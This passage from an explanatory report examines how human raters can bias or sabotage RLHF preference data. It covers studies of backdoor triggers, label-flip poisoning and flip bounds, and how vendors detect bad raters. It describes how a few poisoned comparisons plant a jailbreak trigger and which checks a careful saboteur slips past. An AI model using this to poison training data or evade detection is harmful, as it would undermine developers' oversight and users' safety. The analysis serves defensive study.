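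A bias shared by all raters shifts the recorded preference in a predictable direction, whereas low precision could leave it too high or too low. If every rater is 3 percentage points too likely to choose the longer response, the expected average is 3 percentage points too high with 200 raters or 200,000, whether or not their errors are correlated. The expected squared error of the average is the square of the bias plus the variance, and more ratings reduce only the variance.

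Majority voting makes a shared bias slightly worse. If three raters should each choose the longer response 50% of the time but actually choose it 53% of the time, the majority will choose it 54.5% of the time.

### A backdoor planted by a rater

Researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data *poisoning*, and most of them assume an attacker with more power than a contractor has. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an exception, at least in the attacker's job title. The attacker is a rater who wants to plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes an otherwise safe model obey harmful requests. The rater puts the word into prompts and then prefers the more harmful response. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering some of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, then used the comparisons to train Llama 2 models with 7 billion and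 13 billion parameters.

With no comparisons altered, the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher on 73% of test pairs, with or without the secret word. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to lower that to 42.5% on pairs containing the word, and altering 5% lowered it to 28%. The model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% even with 10% altered, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

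The policy was much harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, the secret word worked on both sizes of model only when Rando and Tramèr had altered at least 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. Altering 3% was enough if they ran reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker. Altering 3% was also enough if they altered only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics.

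The difference between 0.5% and 5% probably arises because the rater never judges what the policy writes during reinforcement learning. A reward model that prefers harmful responses has no effect on the policy until the policy happens to write one and receives a high score for it. Altering more comparisons makes this more likely by strengthening the reward model's false preference and by putting more prompts with the secret word into reinforcement learning. The second effect depends on Rando and Tramèr's assumption that the developer would reuse the raters' prompts there.

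Honest raters would not use the secret word, so all the reward model's ratings on prompts that contain it come from the saboteur. If the saboteur instead preferred harmful responses to ordinary prompts, other raters' honest ratings on similar prompts would outweigh the bad ones.

Some contractors could have done this, because in Anthropic's 2022 project the same person wrote the prompt and rated the responses. The busiest Mechanical Turk workers each supplied about 3% of the comparisons, so if their work was spread evenly across the dataset, one of them could have reached 0.5% but not 5%. But on Project Lily, the prompts come from real ChatGPT users, and a rater can't add a word to them. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels, and they acknowledge that reaching 5% may be impractical.

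A backdoor is also an odd goal for an aggrieved contractor like Cox's, who wanted to make AI worse for everyone. It leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it is only useful to someone who knows the trigger word and wants to misuse the model later.

### Flips that favour longer responses

A rater who can change only the label is "arguably the most realistic scenario", according to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025). Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack in *RLHFPoison* by flipping 5% of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 safety comparisons. They wanted to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer responses, which would cost more for customers who pay by length.

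They compared flips selected by an algorithm with flips selected at random. The name "Random Flip" is a little misleading, because they drew both sets only from comparisons in which the shorter response had won, so every flip favoured the longer response. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Labels | Average length | Responses longer than the unaltered model's | Harmful responses | Reward model's accuracy on safety |
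|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.1 | – | 7.41% | 69.92% |
| 5% flipped towards length at random | 73.5 | 57.09% | 13.65% | 69.86% |
| 5% flipped towards length by the algorithm | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% | 68.95% |

Even the random selection made responses 16% longer. It also nearly doubled the share of harmful responses, although the reward model's accuracy on safety hardly changed. A developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed both effects. The algorithm's selection made responses 36% longer but did less damage to safety. Its advantage held when Wang and colleagues flipped 3%, 10% or 20% of the labels, but not when they flipped 1%.

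No contractor could copy the algorithm, because it had access to the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a worst case. The random selection is closer to what a contractor could do, because it doesn't require knowing what other raters have been given.

One rater would find it hard to submit enough bad ratings. Five per cent of 330,000 comparisons is about 16,500, which would take one person roughly two years of full-time work at 15 minutes each, the limit one Google rater was given per task. Raters could judge the short responses in this dataset much faster, but a single saboteur would still need to do an unusually large share of the work. A group could divide it up, but its members would have to agree on what to favour. No known report describes raters coordinating in this way.

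Fewer bad ratings may be needed to teach a model a rare trait. In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels towards responses with more exclamation marks. Their measure of how often the model used exclamation marks rose from 1.70% to 76.31%, a far larger change than the change in length. Honest raters judging safety probably don't care about exclamation marks, and few pairs of responses are likely to differ much in them. If so, the flips supplied most of the evidence about exclamation marks, despite being only 5% of the dataset.

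The same paper tested flips that favoured length only on questions beginning with "How". This is a little closer to a rater who behaves badly on one sort of prompt, because the prompts already contained the word. When the algorithm chose the flips, the model wrote a longer response than the unaltered model to 70% of "How" questions and 54% of other prompts. When the flips were chosen at random, it did so for only 46% of "How" questions, so this attack depended on seeing the whole dataset.

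### Bad ratings on one topic

Sabotage that concentrates on one topic needs fewer bad ratings, and Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested how much damage it does. Their attacker is the maker of a developer's training software rather than a rater. The software finds comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses them. They used 6,192 of Anthropic's comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech, and reversed between 25% and 100% of that quarter.

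Flipping all the hate speech comparisons lowered one reward model's accuracy on a general test set from 65.74% to 59.08%, and another's from 66.65% to 63.36%. Flipping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by only 2.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. Entezami and Naseh then used these reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, the largest of which had 762 million parameters. They scored the GPT-2 models' responses with a reward model trained on unaltered data.

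The scores shifted noticeably even when only a quarter of the hate speech comparisons were flipped, and usually fell most when all of them were. But the pattern differed between models, and Entezami and Naseh show graphs of scores rather than a win rate or a share of hateful responses, so it is hard to say how much worse the models became. All of the models were also tiny by today's standards.

A contractor doesn't control the training software, but a vendor could create the same pattern by giving one person much of the work on a topic, such as the quarter share in the Bash example. Flipping a quarter of the hate speech comparisons meant reversing about 390, a number one contractor could easily rate. This experiment's numbers therefore fit a lone saboteur better than those in the other studies, even though its attacker isn't a rater.

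The comparison is less exact because the experiment's dataset was small. Those 390 reversals were about 6% of its comparisons, whereas a contractor sabotaging Bash ratings might supply one in 1,800 of the ratings in a much larger dataset. Comparisons on other topics in that dataset would offset some of the damage.

### How many flips an attacker needs

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyze mathematically how flipped labels can affect DPO. They study a simplified policy that represents each response as a fixed list of numbers, so training adjusts only the weight on each number. Flipping a comparison then changes the total gradient on the weights by β times the difference between the two responses' lists, and this change stays the same throughout training.

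Each flip is therefore like an arrow with a fixed length and direction, and the effect of several flips is the sum of their arrows. Suppose there are K flips, none of the arrows is longer than B, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is at most μ. The length L of the combined push then satisfies:

L² ≤ B²K(1 + (K − 1)μ)

μ plays the same role as ρ in the variance formula. If 100 flips each push with a strength of 1, their combined push has a strength of 10 when their directions are unrelated (μ = 0) and 100 when they all point the same way (μ = 1). Yang and colleagues use this bound to identify policies that no set of K flips could produce, because the push required exceeds L.

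They also tested an attack, but on problems they had built to have a solution. They took real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, chose some to flip, worked out which policy those flips would lead to, and gave an algorithm that policy as its target. In a set of 50 comparisons, the algorithm found all seven chosen flips. The policy trained on the altered data was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the target. They also tried a larger case with ten flips among 401 comparisons.

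These results show that a few well-placed flips can steer a simple policy precisely. But the researchers already knew that a few flips could reach their target, so the results don't show that a few flips could make a chatbot do whatever an attacker wants. Flipping seven in 50 also means changing 14% of the data. And like the algorithm in *RLHFPoison*, this one needs access to the whole dataset, which a contractor doesn't have.

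Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result, from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), about attackers who add new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. In Yang and colleagues' summary, the attacker has to add a large number of comparisons, proportional to the size of the original dataset. An attacker who needed to add 1,000 comparisons to a dataset of 20,000 would need to add about 10,000 to a dataset of 200,000.

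This is true even though the attacker Nika and colleagues imagine is far more powerful than any contractor. That attacker knows everything about the training setup and can produce a response with any characteristics the attack requires.

Much the same should be true of flips. Honest comparisons push training away from a policy that contradicts them, and their combined push grows with their number, whereas the push from a single flip can't exceed 2β. If a dataset grows tenfold but keeps the same mix of comparisons, the minimum number of flips needed also grows roughly tenfold. Rando and Tramèr likewise concluded from their experiments that the share of altered comparisons matters more than the number of altered prompts the policy sees during training. A contractor's 500 bad ratings will therefore do less harm in a bigger dataset, as long as the extra ratings cover the same subjects.

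Cox's contractor doesn't seem to have had a particular target. Even when they picked the worst response, it might be too long on one prompt and factually wrong on the next. Picking the worst response opposes whatever honest raters favour, so their ratings counteract it the most. The contractor's ratings probably weakened preferences as random flips do, unless the contractor was one of only a few people rating some subject.

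### Stress, haste and borrowed opinions

Raters could also push a model in one direction without planning to or wanting to harm it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress might lead raters to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge and validate the user's feelings and put off giving advice. The stress might come from distressing prompts in the rating work itself or from earlier work labelling violent or abusive material. People who work for the same vendor often share schedules, rules and kinds of material, so many of them could develop this preference at the same time.

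In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of ratings come from people under stress, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating response. The recorded preference for that response then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the learned gap moves by 0.12. With β at 0.1, the best policy's odds of writing the validating response over the other would more than triple. The 20% and the 15 points are assumptions chosen to show how the mechanism would work, not estimates from data.

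The proposal offers a hypothesis and a plan to test it, but nobody has measured the effect. Most of the public evidence about distress among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare chatbot responses. The most direct test would be to check whether raters' preference for validating responses grows as they see more disturbing material. Only companies with access to raters' records could run this test.

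Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study that outsiders could run. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, and compare how they respond to people in distress and to neutral questions. The pilot would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. It couldn't show that stressed raters had caused any difference between models, because companies may also make their chatbots warm on purpose.

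If the hypothesis is right, common checks could miss the problem. Raters who have all shifted their ratings in the same way will still agree with each other. A reward model tested on comparisons from the same raters will also look accurate, because those comparisons contain the same bias.

Haste could also push raters' errors in the same direction. If people who are short of time skim both responses and tend to choose the longer or more confident one, their mistakes will add up instead of cancelling. The randomly selected flips in *RLHFPoison* give a rough idea of the result, since they made the model's responses longer without any coordination between raters. But the published accounts of rushed raters don't include their ratings, so there is no direct evidence that haste has this effect.

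Raters who secretly use the same chatbot to do their work may have the most strongly correlated errors. If 30 raters do this and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, their ratings are worth about as much as those of 1.2 independent raters. They will also share any bias the chatbot has. Suppose it always picks the more flattering response, and those 30 are among 300 equally busy raters. On pairs where honest raters are evenly split, the flattering response will win 55% of the time, just as it would if 30 saboteurs had agreed to reward flattery.

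## How vendors and laboratories catch bad raters

Vendors and laboratories mostly check for raters who lack the right skills, don't read the responses or get a chatbot to do the work. No publicly documented check is designed specifically to detect sabotage, though several would catch a saboteur who gives enough bad ratings. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, say that the current system relies on "an honor code or some cumbersome expert-based checking". They also point out that a company can't judge a rater by how well the finished model performs, because the model's training data mixes the work of many people and of AI. The company therefore has to examine the ratings themselves.

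### Before the first task

Mercor starts with an interview. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned a contractor, called Katya in the article, about her CV. To take the job, she also had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet. That may keep out people without the expertise, but an interview can't reveal whether an applicant holds a grudge or will develop one on the job.

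Some projects make annotators pass an exam before they start. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, annotators had to score over 70%. An exam keeps out people who can't do the task, but a saboteur can answer it honestly and then invert ratings once the work begins.

Crowdsourcing platforms also let buyers filter workers by their record. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. They accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. This improved agreement in trials, but a few busy workers who didn't read the posts still got through. Buyers are often reluctant to reject work, so careless workers can keep a high approval rate.

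An entry check is also useless if the person who passes it isn't the one who does the work. The actual worker may be honest and good at the job, but the vendor hasn't tested them. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by AlgorithmWatch, describes owners of American and European accounts who hire people in other countries to do their tasks and split the pay. Business Insider, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found supposedly verified accounts for sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

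### Gold questions

Once the work starts, a vendor can mix in gold questions, whose answers it already knows. Suppose a rater gets 20 of them and needs 14 right to pass. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time will fail 0.2% of the time, and a random rater will pass 5.8% of the time. If the honest rater started inverting one answer in five, they would be right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and pass 75% of the time.

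The table gives the chance of passing this test, a stricter one and a longer one, if each answer is independent of the others.

| Rater | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 81 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 90% of the time | 99.8% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Inverts one task in ten | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Inverts one task in five | 75% | 20% | 7% |
| Chooses at random | 5.8% | 0.1% | almost never |
| Inverts every task | almost never | almost never | almost never |

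Raising the pass mark from 14 to 17 catches more saboteurs but also fails many more honest raters. In a group of 300 raters, one of whom inverts one task in five, a pass mark of 17 would catch the saboteur 80% of the time and fail about 40 honest people. A pass mark of 14 would catch the saboteur 25% of the time and fail an average of 0.7 honest people, so someone who fails is still more likely to be honest than not.

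A longer test is fairer but slower. If one task in ten is a gold question, a rater has to do 1,000 tasks to answer 100 gold questions. At 15 minutes per task, that would take 250 hours. By then, someone who inverts their rating on one task in five has spoiled 180 real comparisons.

Asking more questions doesn't help if the pass mark is too low. *MultiProSE* put 100 texts with known labels into each round of work and discarded work that scored below 70%, the same proportion as 14 out of 20. On a test of 100 comparisons with that pass mark, a rater who inverts one task in five would pass about 85% of the time, more often than on the short test. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict, used 50 control posts and replaced anyone who scored below 80%. By the same arithmetic, this saboteur would pass that test about 21% of the time, and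 0.9% of honest raters would fail it.

A gold score is also weak evidence of intent unless it falls far below 50%. An honest rater who is right 74% of the time will average the same score as one who could be right 90% of the time but inverts one task in five.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that older quality checks work poorly for preference data because raters differ and there is no true label to check them against. It therefore recommends gold questions that have very certain answers but look like ordinary tasks. The researchers used a reward model to help select some of these questions, and found that they were a better guide to raters' behavior than the traditional method of hiding an instruction in a question to see who follows it.

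But a saboteur can pass questions with very certain answers by rating obvious comparisons honestly and inverting only the close ones. Gold questions about recipes won't catch someone who inverts only ratings of Bash code. Two researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed the general point that gold labels miss problems if they don't represent what the project is trying to measure.

Giving raters feedback creates another weakness. The *MultiProSE* team told annotators when they had got a gold text wrong, which helps honest annotators improve but also lets saboteurs identify which texts are tests.

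### Agreement with other raters

An agreement check works without known answers, but several people have to rate the same comparison. If each comparison normally gets one rating, the vendor has to pay for extra ratings on at least a sample.

Rizoiu and colleagues had eight workers label each post. In their best trial, 79.8% of labels matched the majority, but in the first two full batches only 74.6% and 71.0% did. They found that a few prolific workers were labelling at random or following a fixed pattern. They calculated each worker's *Majority Agreement Proportion* (MAP), the share of that worker's labels that matched the majority choice of the other workers. They flagged anyone below 0.25 as malicious and had the posts labelled again, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches they allowed only workers who had a MAP of at least 0.5 and had already labelled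 at least 20 posts.

Some of that improvement was automatic, because removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. The 0.25 threshold is also very low. With three labels to choose from, someone who picks at random will match the majority about a third of the time. Someone who always answers "neither" would match it much more often and easily qualify for the allowlist, since 78% of the posts in the finished dataset had that label.

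The thresholds would work even worse on comparisons, which have only two possible answers. On pairs that honest raters split 75 to 25, an honest rater would match the majority of seven honest colleagues about 71% of the time, a rater who inverts a fifth of their choices 63%, and a rater who inverts every choice 29%. The check works much better on pairs where honest raters nearly all agree, but a careful saboteur will rate those pairs honestly.

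A vendor that tries to catch saboteurs by demanding more agreement will start to remove honest people with unusual tastes. Suppose 80 of 100 equally busy raters prefer gentle answers and the other 20 honestly prefer blunt ones, so the recorded preference for gentle answers is 80%. If the vendor dismisses ten of the 20 for low agreement, the recorded preference rises to 89%, and the reward model learns a gap of 2.08 between gentle and blunt answers instead of 1.39. If saboteurs had inverted 5% of the ratings and the vendor had done nothing, the recorded preference would have been 77%, about a third as much distortion as the dismissals caused.

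Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (*Balancing Quality and Variation*, 2025) found a similar trade-off in two real datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged whether 350 items were harmful. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of such work. The researchers ranked the raters by reliability using three common methods, then removed the lowest-ranked.

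On the harm dataset, two of the methods sorted spammers from honest raters better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. They did best when they removed 2% to 4%. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answer away from the honest raters' answers and often reduced the variety of opinion in the data.

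The methods failed partly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random, and someone who always gives the most popular answer will often agree with others. Repetition is easier to spot in comparisons if the vendor shuffles the order of the responses, because someone who always picks the one on the left will be right only about half the time. The two datasets were small, and neither contained comparisons or a known saboteur, but they show that low agreement is weak grounds for dismissing a rater when the task is a matter of opinion.

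Agreement checks can also change the ratings that honest people give. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, concludes that workers in insecure jobs often put compliance before their honest opinion because they fear losing money. A rater who prefers the blunt answer but expects colleagues to choose the gentle one has a reason to choose the gentle one too. Agreement then goes up, and the vendor may take this as a sign of better data, even though the data no longer includes that rater's real opinion.

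When nearly all annotators disagree, the instructions are usually unclear or the question has no answer. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who responded to such disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them. This punishes annotators for the managers' mistake, and the next group will have the same trouble if the instructions don't change.

### Repeated items

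A vendor can check whether a rater gives the same answer to the same question twice, instead of comparing raters with each other. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported measuring it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose four tests of consistency:

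- Temporal consistency: does the rater judge the same item the same way on different occasions?
- Framing consistency: does the judgement survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take a similar position on different items that involve the same value?

They applied the first two to existing data and found that ordinary raters often fail. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, they compared the scores each person gave to near-identical exchanges. About 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, about the harmfulness of prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety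 systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues also couldn't use people's demographic, political or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent. They conclude that a few bad annotators don't fully explain the inconsistency, and that it persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

Repeating a comparison is a good way to expose raters who choose at random, because they will make the same choice only half the time. Anyone who always picks the response on the left will contradict themselves whenever the vendor swaps the order. But these tests would miss a saboteur who always picks the worse response, because that person is as consistent as an honest rater. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with honest raters who misunderstand "helpful" in the same way every time.

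Raters who sabotage only some of their ratings are easier to detect than those who sabotage all of them. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time. If one of them had inverted a fifth of their ratings at random, that rater's figure would have dropped to about 56%. A vendor would need around 75 repeated comparisons for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and honest raters also vary in how often they repeat their choices.

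Removing inconsistent raters also has a drawback. In the harmfulness data, the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. They acknowledge that testing everyone would be expensive and suggest repeating a small number of items instead.

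### Speed and written reasons

Timing is the easiest check, because the software already records it. If two responses have 500 words each and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading both takes four minutes, so a rating submitted after 20 seconds is almost certainly careless. OpenAI's reviewers treat very fast work as a warning sign, according to Cox. But timing can miss people who rate at random and leave the page open while they do something else. It can also miss saboteurs, who have to read both responses to pick the worse one on purpose.

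Vendors also penalise slowness, which can damage honest work by putting pressure on the people who check facts most carefully. The laboratory that cut Victoria's time per task withheld her pay when she went over. Business Insider, quoted in Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, spoke to five contractors whose accounts Handshake had suspended without warning around the start of 2026. Handshake's support staff told one contractor that they had broken "one or more" of three requirements, including one about the time spent on tasks.

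Requiring raters to justify their choices in writing makes careless clicking harder, because they have to find something to say about the responses. It would also catch some saboteurs, such as one who defends a wrong sum. But on a matter of taste, a saboteur can write that the better response was too long or too formal, and a reviewer can't tell that the saboteur doesn't believe it. A chatbot can also write a plausible reason for either choice in seconds.

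### Human review

The most common check among the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was to read a sample of the annotations and see if they seemed right, which eight of them did. Seven calculated agreement between annotators, and four used gold labels. The researchers tended to blame errors on tiredness and shortcuts more than on cheating. Most had worked on small projects in education or law, though, so their habits may not match those of a vendor with thousands of raters.

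The most detailed leaked instructions are for contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI. One document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because "They are not reliable." It also bars them from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers who suspect that someone has used a chatbot should not explain why, since "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." The document also tells them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Contractors told Cox that the clues include repetitive words and too many dashes.

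These instructions are about AI use, and a saboteur who writes their own justifications at a normal speed would show none of the signs. Looking for a pattern is sensible for catching sabotage too, but a reviewer would need to see enough of one person's choices to notice that they keep rejecting the better answer.

Occasional sabotage is hard to detect from a small sample of a rater's work. Suppose a rater inverts one choice in ten and a reviewer checks 25 of their comparisons. If the reviewer agrees with honest raters 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022, they would disagree on average with an honest rater about 9.3 times out of 25 and with this saboteur about 9.9 times. No reviewer could tell the two apart from those numbers. Checking the clearest comparisons might work better, but only if the saboteur was careless enough to invert some of them.

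Keeping the reasons for suspicion secret makes the check harder to evade, but accused contractors can't defend themselves against evidence they haven't seen. Someone who writes formally, or who learned English from textbooks, might well be mistaken for a chatbot. Cox doesn't say whether contractors on these projects can appeal.

### Removal and false accusations

Scale AI has banned some contractors by mistake, according to its own records. In 2025, Business Insider found that the company had kept lists of its contractors in Google Docs that anyone could open. It reported that one list named nearly 1,000 contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that other spreadsheets put labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating" next to contractors' personal email addresses. One file was called "Good and Bad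 Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers".

Nobody outside Scale can turn that figure into an error rate, because the company hasn't said how many people it banned. A thousand mistakes would be 1% of 100,000 bans but 50% of 2,000. The list shows that Scale recognised some of its errors. But people were also wrongly labelled as cheats in a public document, and lifting their bans would not undo that harm.

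A wrongful suspension can be costly even without publicity. Four of the five Handshake contractors told Business Insider that they hadn't been paid for their work. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, makes the unverified claim that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without explanation or appeal and kept the money in them. 404 Media interviewed Mechanical Turk workers who couldn't get into their accounts, and some couldn't reach money they had already earned. Mechanical Turk work had been the largest part of one worker's income.

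False accusations also hurt vendors, who have to replace a trained rater and may not find another in a small specialism. If a vendor wrongly fires one of four Bash raters, a saboteur among the other three goes from supplying a quarter of the ratings to a third. Scale's bans on whole countries made this worse, because they shut out every honest rater there, while someone who had bought an account from another country could keep working.

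Removing a saboteur doesn't repair the data they produced. Rizoiu and colleagues had the suspect posts labelled again, but a vendor can do this only if it knows who rated what and hasn't yet delivered the work. After delivery, the buyer needs to know which ratings to drop, and the vendor may be reluctant to admit that it sold bad data.

### The argument over monitoring

Critics object that the monitoring software Katya had to install is intrusive and that workers have little real choice about it. Katya was out of work and short of money when the offer came, and signed at once. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that at least seven class actions were filed against Mercor within two weeks. One alleges that the company collected biometric information, interview recordings and data from monitoring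 workers' computers, and passed them to its partners.

Mercor said it took privacy seriously, called the accusations speculative and promised to disprove them in court. It told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse because clients are paying for its experts' own judgement. Misuse is a real problem. Contractors themselves say that AI use is common. People also sell verified accounts, and Scale's spammers kept returning after it had removed them. A vendor that never checked who was doing the work would be cheating its clients and its honest raters.

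Monitoring software can detect that a rater has pasted text from a chatbot or that a different person has logged in, but it is much less suited to detecting sabotage. A recording of a saboteur's screen would show someone reading two responses for a few minutes and then choosing one, as an honest rater would. Monitoring might even make sabotage more likely if it adds to raters' resentment, though nobody has tested this.

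## Estimating each rater's reliability and training on doubtful labels

A developer who can't tell which raters are saboteurs can still limit the damage they do. The developer can estimate each rater's reliability from the ratings and weight their choices accordingly, or change the training formula to allow for some false choices. Most of these methods leave the bad ratings in the dataset. The known tests of these methods used honest disagreement or artificially reversed choices.

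### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for estimating each rater's reliability in 1979, for cases where several people answer the same questions and nobody knows the right answers.

Suppose five people rate a large set of comparisons, each of which has one clearly better response. Four are honest and right 80% of the time. The fifth is equally skilled but inverts every choice, and so is right 20% of the time. The method then works as follows:

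1. Guess the true answers by majority vote. These guesses are right 85% of the time.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing their choices with the guesses. Each honest rater matches about 81% of them, and the saboteur matches 34%.
3. Revise the answers, giving more weight to accurate raters and counting the saboteur's votes in reverse. This matters when the honest raters split two against two, because the saboteur had been settling those cases, usually wrongly. The answers are now right 94% of the time.
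4. Estimate the error rates again from the revised answers. The saboteur now matches only 19% of them. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Four honest raters who broke ties with a coin flip would be right 90% of the time, and five would be right 94%. Once the method has identified the saboteur, that person's ratings are therefore as useful as a fifth honest rater's.

The full method is a little more careful than this. It keeps a probability for each possible answer instead of a firm guess, and gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer:

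P(true answer is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π(t) is how common answer t is overall, and C₁(t, y₁) is the chance that rater 1 gives answer y₁ when the truth is t. Separate error rates for each true answer can expose someone who always picks the response on the left, because all of that person's errors occur when the right response is better.

If a rater is right with probability η whichever response is better, a vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by η/(1 − η). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of:

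ln(η/(1 − η))

A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. One who chooses at random has a weight of ln 1, or zero, so their votes have no effect. One who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for A counts as much toward B as a vote for B from an honest rater who is right 80% of the time.

### A reliability score in the Bradley-Terry formula

Dawid and Skene's method looks for a right answer, but many comparisons are matters of degree. In 2013 Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a reliability η within the Bradley-Terry formula:

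P(rater k prefers A) = ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ)

As before, Δ is the true gap between the scores of A and B. This is the dilution formula for inverted ratings, except that each rater has their own share of inverted choices, 1 − η. The amount by which an honest rater's probability of choosing A exceeds 1/2 is therefore multiplied by 2η − 1, which is 1 for an honest rater, 0 for a random one and −1 for one who inverts every choice. The developer looks for the scores and reliabilities that together make the recorded choices most probable.

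When two responses are nearly tied, a rating carries (2η − 1)² times as much information as an honest rating. This factor is 1 for an honest rater and for a rater who inverts every choice, but only 0.36 for one who inverts one choice in five.

Ratings from someone who inverts only some of their choices are therefore harder to use than ratings from someone who always inverts. A rater who inverts half their choices and rates the rest honestly has an η of 0.5, so the method gives their ratings no weight, although both halves would be fully informative if the developer could separate them. If Cox's contractor split the work evenly between random and inverted choices, η would be 0.25 and each rating would be worth a quarter of an honest one. If the contractor did this one day in ten and rated honestly on the other nine, η would be 0.925 and each rating would be worth 0.72 of an honest one.

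A developer could estimate a separate η for each rater's work on each day or subject, but each estimate would rest on fewer ratings. A single η per rater can help a saboteur who rates obvious pairs honestly and inverts the close ones, because the honest ratings produce a high reliability estimate that the method also applies to the inverted ratings.

### What reliability estimates depend on

Dawid and Skene's method needs more than one person to rate the same comparison, because it checks raters against each other. Crowd-BT doesn't need this overlap if a reward model supplies the scores, because the developer can then check a rater against predictions learned from other people's choices on similar pairs.

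Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that 75% of honest raters will choose a certain response in each of many pairs. A rater who inverts every choice will choose it 25% of the time and stand out within a few dozen ratings. A rater who inverts one choice in ten will choose it 70% of the time, and that 5-point difference reaches twice its standard error after about 340 ratings. This check is weaker in a subject with only four raters, where the saboteur's own choices have helped train the reward model.

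These methods also need an honest majority, or some other way to tell which side is honest. If a developer reverses every score and replaces every η with 1 − η, Crowd-BT's formula gives the same probabilities, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a few people are inverting their choices or everyone else is. Starting from the majority vote amounts to assuming that the majority is honest, whereas gold questions could provide outside evidence. If two of three Bash raters inverted everything and the developer used neither gold questions nor ratings from other subjects, the method would identify the honest rater as the saboteur and reverse their votes.

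Raters' mistakes must also be independent. Suppose three of five raters secretly use the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while the other two are honest and right 80% of the time. The three always agree, so they form the majority on every item. The method therefore adopts the chatbot's labels and rates the three as perfectly reliable. The honest raters match those labels only 62% of the time, so the method gives them less weight even though they are more accurate.

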